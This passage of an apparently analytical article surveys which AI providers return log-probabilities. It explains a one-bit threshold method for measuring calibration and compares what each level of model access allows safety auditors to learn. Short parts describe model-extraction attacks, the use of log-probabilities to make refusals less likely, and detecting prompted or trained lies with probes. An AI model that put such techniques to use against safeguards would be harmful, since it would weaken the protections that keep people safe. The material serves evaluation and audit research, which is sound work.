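Google's change was more deliberate. When Dong promoted the feature in July 2025, customers could get log-probabilities for the chosen token and up to 20 alternatives at each position. By April 2026, developers were reporting in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had stopped working overnight, with an error message that the models did not support log-probabilities. J_Kvt asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug.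 The answer, posted by late August 2026, was that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended.

That answer does not settle the question for Gemini 4. The status of the older Gemini 2.5 models is also slightly unclear. One developer in the earlier thread reported that they had stopped returning log-probabilities too, but J_Kvt later found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, so the loss was either temporary or limited to other versions.

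Anthropic has never returned log-probabilities to customers, according to the O'Reilly article. If so, Jones and colleagues had access that customers don't, because their forecasts of rare outputs used the probabilities that Claude models gave to dangerous sentences.

For xAI and DeepSeek, the best evidence is a 2025 survey by Chauvin and colleagues, made for their work on tracking changes. They sent requests to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that replied, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Every available xAI model returned them, with eight values per token. Fireworks and Azure returned five, and the other providers that returned any, including DeepSeek, returned 20. xAI or DeepSeek may have changed its policy since.

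Outsiders can study a larger share of models than 23%, because that figure counts endpoints. Several providers may serve the same open-weight model, and a researcher needs only one of them to return log-probabilities. If none does, the researcher can run the model privately.

| Models | Log-probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | OpenAI's guide, November 2026 |
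| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Very probably none | Inferred from two OpenAI guides, November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently available with reasoning off | OpenAI's guide, November 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Generated token, and sometimes a list of alternatives | Developers' tests |
| Gemini 3 models | None | Answer on Google's forum, by August 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 alternatives | Dong, July 2025; still working for J_Kvt in 2026 |
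| Claude models | None | O'Reilly article |
| xAI's models | Top 8 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepSeek's own service | Top 20 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Open-weight models, run privately | All | Follows from having the weights |

Even where log-probabilities remain available, a provider can make them more expensive to collect. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues noticed that requests to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter had begun to require at least 16 output tokens, though their tracker needs only one. At GPT-4.1's prices, the new minimum would raise the tracker's annual cost from $0.14 to about $1.70. That is still trivial, but a high enough minimum would make tracking expensive.

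### Why providers withhold them

OpenAI's guides and the answer on Google's forum give no reason for these restrictions, so any account of the motives is partly inference.

The O'Reilly article points to distillation, or training one model to imitate another. Log-probabilities make each training example more informative. If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, a single sampled reply shows an imitator only which word came up. Estimating the 0.11 with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 980 samples, while a list of log-probabilities gives all three values at once. The article treats the concern as legitimate but notes that a top-20 list is a poor substitute for the full distribution. Withholding the list also doesn't prevent distillation, since a competitor can still train on the text.

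Model extraction has the clearest documented link to a change in policy, because OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces after researchers showed that they could recover a model's final layer. That attack combined log-probabilities with the ability to alter chosen logits, so providers can block the combination without removing either feature. As far as Carlini and colleagues knew in 2024, no commercial provider had ever offered full log-probability vectors.

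Log-probabilities could also help attackers, because they can show that a change to a prompt has made a refusal less likely even when the model still refuses.

OpenAI's rule may exist partly because the company doesn't support customer control over sampling in its reasoning models, whether for engineering reasons or to protect quality. With reasoning on, developers also have to remove temperature and top-p, which return no data, so concern about distillation is unlikely to explain the whole rule.

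### The case for access

The O'Reilly article argues that developers need log-probabilities to judge how reliable an answer is. A developer in medicine or law should know when a model gives two competing answers nearly equal probability, and the text doesn't show this. The article recommends that providers return at least the top 20 log-probabilities for the entire output, including the reasoning, and suggests a separate advanced interface for customers who need them. It calls withholding them "a policy choice, not a technical limitation".

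The author overstates part of that case by treating log-probabilities as a sign of how confident the model is in its answer. When asked to flip a coin, GPT-4.1 put a probability of about 1.0 on "heads". There is a stronger case for requesting log-probabilities on the reasoning than the article gives. In some models, the first sentence of the reasoning can determine whether the model refuses, and log-probabilities at that point would show how likely it was to start differently. OpenAI doesn't return even the text of the reasoning, and according to the article, Google and Anthropic give only summaries.

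Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published AI research and interviewed researchers about the access they needed. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background information such as training data or earlier versions. Log-probabilities fall under sampling, as the next level of access above plain text.

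Researchers told Bucknall and Trager in interviews that limited access had influenced what they studied and had led them to drop some projects, especially on behaviour found only in the most capable models. Lack of information about a model also kept the researchers from explaining their results. But Bucknall and Trager found that plain sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, because those evaluations measured behaviour. The researchers expected sampling to become inadequate as models advanced.

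That finding makes the loss look smaller than the O'Reilly article suggests. Researchers need only the model's text to measure a refusal rate, test for dangerous knowledge or compare two system prompts. The loss affects a narrower set of studies, those that estimate how often a rare behavior occurs or distinguish cases in which the text is always the same.

### Repeated sampling on current interfaces

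Outside researchers can estimate ordinary refusal rates by sampling any model. They lose little from OpenAI's restriction here, because they would have to sample a reasoning model many times anyway to average over its chains of reasoning.

Current interfaces make sampling less convenient than it was. OpenAI's newer models reject the parameter that requests several replies at once, so researchers have to resend the prompt for each reply. Researchers also can't set the temperature when reasoning is on, so their results describe the model under OpenAI's settings. This is appropriate for estimating what users will see, but it makes the results harder to compare with published work, much of which sampled at a temperature of 1 or used greedy decoding.

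The fixed temperature also rules out Chauvin and colleagues' text-only tracker, which needs a temperature close to 0. Hidden reasoning would make the replies vary even more. An auditor of GPT-6 Astra therefore probably has to rely on benchmark scores or comparisons of longer replies, which cost far more and miss small changes.

OpenAI has also deprecated two other features that help researchers, meaning it advises against relying on them and may remove them. One is a seed that makes repeated replies more alike, and the other is a "fingerprint" that identifies the configuration running the model. Researchers could use the fingerprint to detect a change between two rounds of testing, although it was only OpenAI's own report.

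No matter how many replies a researcher samples, they can't tell which prompts the model is more likely to refuse if it refuses all of them every time. They also can't assign a probability to a dangerous sentence that the model hasn't written.

### Measuring calibration with one query per question

Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (September 2026) recover some numerical information without log-probabilities. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, they use token biases, which let a customer add a chosen amount to a token's logit, to measure how well a model's hidden probabilities match the truth across a set of questions. They use each question only once.

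The model has to answer each question with one of two labels, such as "A" for true and "B" for false. If their logits are z₊ and z₋, the hidden probability of "A" is

S = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₊ − z₋)))

The researcher picks a threshold t between 0 and 1 and adds this bias to the logit of "A":

b = −ln(t / (1 − t))

Under greedy decoding, the model then writes "A" exactly when S is at least t. For a threshold of 0.8, the bias is −1.39. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.9, that token leads by 2.20. The bias cuts the lead to 0.81, so the model still writes "A". At a probability of 0.7, the lead is only 0.85, so the model writes "B". Each reply therefore shows only whether the hidden probability is at least 0.8.

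One such comparison says very little about a single question, but random thresholds make the average informative. To estimate the Brier score, Plaud and colleagues draw a threshold T at random for each question and record

2(1 − T) if the statement is true and S < T

2T if the statement is false and S ≥ T

0 otherwise

Suppose a statement is true and the hidden probability is 0.9, so its Brier score is 0.1², or 0.01. The threshold T falls below 0.9 nine times in ten, and the recorded value is then 0. Otherwise T lies between 0.9 and 1, and the recorded value is 2(1 − T), which averages 0.1. The overall average is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which matches the Brier score.

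The random thresholds add noise, which contributes at most 0.018 to the standard error with 1,000 questions. The noise is much worse for log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily, so Plaud and colleagues choose more thresholds near 0 and 1 when they estimate it.

Calibration error is harder to estimate because it depends on how many questions fall into each range of probability. Plaud and colleagues divide the questions into equal groups and give each group its own threshold. Suppose that 60% of one group have a hidden probability of at least 0.7, and 40% of another have at least 0.8. About 20% of all questions then have a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. If true statements above the threshold make up 45% of the first group and 33% of the second, then true statements in that range make up 12% of all questions. With a typical probability of 0.75, a well-calibrated model would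 have 15%. The model is therefore overconfident in this range, which adds 0.03 to the total error.

This estimate compares different questions, so chance differences between the groups add to the error. The guaranteed convergence rates imply that halving the typical error takes about 32 times as many questions, versus 8 times as many for someone who can see the probabilities. In simulations, the errors shrank at about these rates. Because the method adds up the sizes of the errors in each range, random errors can't cancel out, so a perfectly calibrated model will usually appear slightly miscalibrated.

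Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the hidden probabilities only to check the results. With one query per question, its estimate of calibration error was much closer to the reference value than the estimate obtained by asking the models to state their confidence. The approach Carlini and colleagues had used, which finds each hidden probability through repeated biased queries, needed four or five queries per question for similar accuracy.

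They also used the comparisons to choose a temperature that corrects a model's overconfidence or underconfidence. A temperature fitted on 1,024 questions achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with full access to the probabilities.

In safety research, the method could measure how well calibrated a model is when asked "Is this request harmful?" The same comparisons could show how well it ranks requests, though Plaud and colleagues don't propose this. At each threshold, the share of harmful requests scoring above it is the detection rate, and the share of harmless ones is the false positive rate. These two rates across all thresholds determine the AUROC. An auditor could therefore tell whether a detector ranks requests badly or merely has the wrong threshold, as Llama Guard 3 seemed to have on persuasive prompts.

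The method doesn't recover the probability for any particular request, and it needs a correct label for every request. It also can't show why the model gave its answer. With a reasoning model, each comparison would also depend on the chain of reasoning before it. If the provider applied the bias during the reasoning too, the bias could change the reasoning itself.

Access may be the largest obstacle to the method. OpenAI's reference page lists token biases between −100 and 100, a more than sufficient range, but doesn't specify which models accept them. The third-party notes *openai chat completions* list the setting as unavailable on OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. These notes are unreliable, because they also list log-probabilities as unavailable on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and developers did get them from those models. The method also needs greedy decoding, and OpenAI doesn't let users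 set the temperature with reasoning on. The OpenAI models that allow it with reasoning off apparently return log-probabilities anyway. The method would be most useful on an interface that withholds log-probabilities but allows token biases and a temperature of 0, and none of the leading closed models clearly has one.

### What each level of access makes possible

The table compares five levels of access. "Full distribution" means the log-probability of every token at every position in any text the researcher supplies. "Hidden states" means the researcher can both read and change them.

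| Question | Text | Log-probability of the generated token | Top 20 | Full distribution | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the service changed? | Yes, cheaply only if the temperature is adjustable | Probably, with less data per call | Yes, very cheaply | Yes, with hints about the kind of change | Yes |
| How often will the model refuse? | Count refusals in many replies | An upper or lower limit from one call | One call, if refusal openings are on the list | One call for any list of openings | Adds tests of what causes refusals |
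| Does it represent a request as harmful? | Ask it, with weak evidence of a link | Slightly more than text | A graded answer to the harm question | Little more than the top 20 | Probes and interventions, with mixed results |
| Is a factual answer wrong? | Finds errors that vary | Weak signal on repeated errors | Adds the probability that the model calls the answer true | Scores answers the model didn't give | Best results on repeated errors, with labelled training data |
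| Is the model lying? | Follow-up questions | Slightly more than text | Good on prompted lies, near chance on trained ones | Untested | Similar on prompted lies, somewhat better on trained ones |
| How likely is a rare harmful reply? | About 3/p replies to see one | Exact probability of replies that occur | Chosen strings, if every token is on the list | Any chosen string | Whole categories of reply, by sampling from a steered copy |

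The entries on refusal assume that the model answers without reasoning first. For a reasoning model, researchers have to sample many chains of thought, whatever their level of access.

Having the top 20 log-probabilities instead of only text mainly saves researchers money. The list gives new information about refusals that never vary and about rare replies, but for most other questions, researchers can learn much of the same from more samples or a better follow-up question. A single log-probability for the generated token is less useful than it may seem, because it doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the alternatives. If the model opens with "Here" at a probability of 0.6, refusal openings have a combined probability of at most 0.4, but the true figure could be 0.30 or 0.003.

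The full distribution is most useful when the token of interest is unlikely. With it, a researcher could compare the probability of a harmful sentence in two versions of a model, or track a refusal phrase that has dropped off the list of most likely tokens. Both tasks require only the values for tokens the researcher has chosen in advance, not all 150,000.

To answer causal questions, researchers need to change hidden states as well as read them. Bucknall and Trager distinguish inspecting a model from modifying it. A provider could allow only inspection, which would limit researchers to probes.

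### Access for vetted researchers

Bucknall and Trager propose that providers build "research APIs", interfaces for sufficiently trusted researchers with sufficiently relevant projects. They would return logits, keep old model versions available, allow fine-tuning, and give access to families of related models that differ in size or training. Researchers would also learn which model they were using and how its maker had trained it. Because this would expose sensitive information, the proposal includes strong security.

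Stable model versions deserve as much attention as access to logits. Researchers can't repeat a log-probability measurement once the provider replaces the model, and they can't compare an instruction-tuned model with its base version if only one of them is available.

Vetting also removes much of the risk of distillation, because an evaluator who scores a few thousand agreed prompts under contract is far less of a threat than an anonymous customer with an unlimited budget. Some risk of extraction remains, because a few thousand full log-probability vectors are enough to reveal a model's width and most of the structure of its final layer.

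Providers could avoid that problem by scoring only tokens the researcher has specified, which Bucknall and Trager mention as one way to provide this access. Suppose an evaluator may score 50 fixed tokens, such as common refusal openings, "yes" and "no". Whatever prompts the evaluator tries, the results form a table with 50 rows. Its rank can't exceed 50, so it can't reveal a width of several thousand. This interface would be enough for refusal scores and harm questions, even when the tokens rank below the top 20. Rare harmful strings would need a longer list and therefore a stricter limit on the number of queries.

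Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits require more than access to a model's inputs and outputs. Auditors who can inspect and modify a model can search for failures more efficiently, test explanations for them and fine-tune the model to reveal abilities it doesn't normally show. The researchers also want auditors to have information about training and deployment, and suggest that companies could protect their models with technical, physical and legal safeguards.

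The evidence on rare outputs supports the case for deeper access, since sampling from a steered model let researchers estimate probabilities that ordinary sampling would have missed. The evidence on prompted lies and harm judgments is weaker, since log-probabilities did about as well as probes. Deeper access lets auditors run better experiments, but a probe score isn't automatically better evidence than the model's output.

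Companies that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, after release, to models that pose systemic risk. This access covers the most capable versions, their chains of thought where these exist, and the versions with the fewest safety measures. It would remove two major obstacles, hidden reasoning and the lack of a less restricted version for comparison. The commitment for released models doesn't include logits or hidden states, so evaluators who want to score a rare reply or test what causes a refusal would have to negotiate for them separately.
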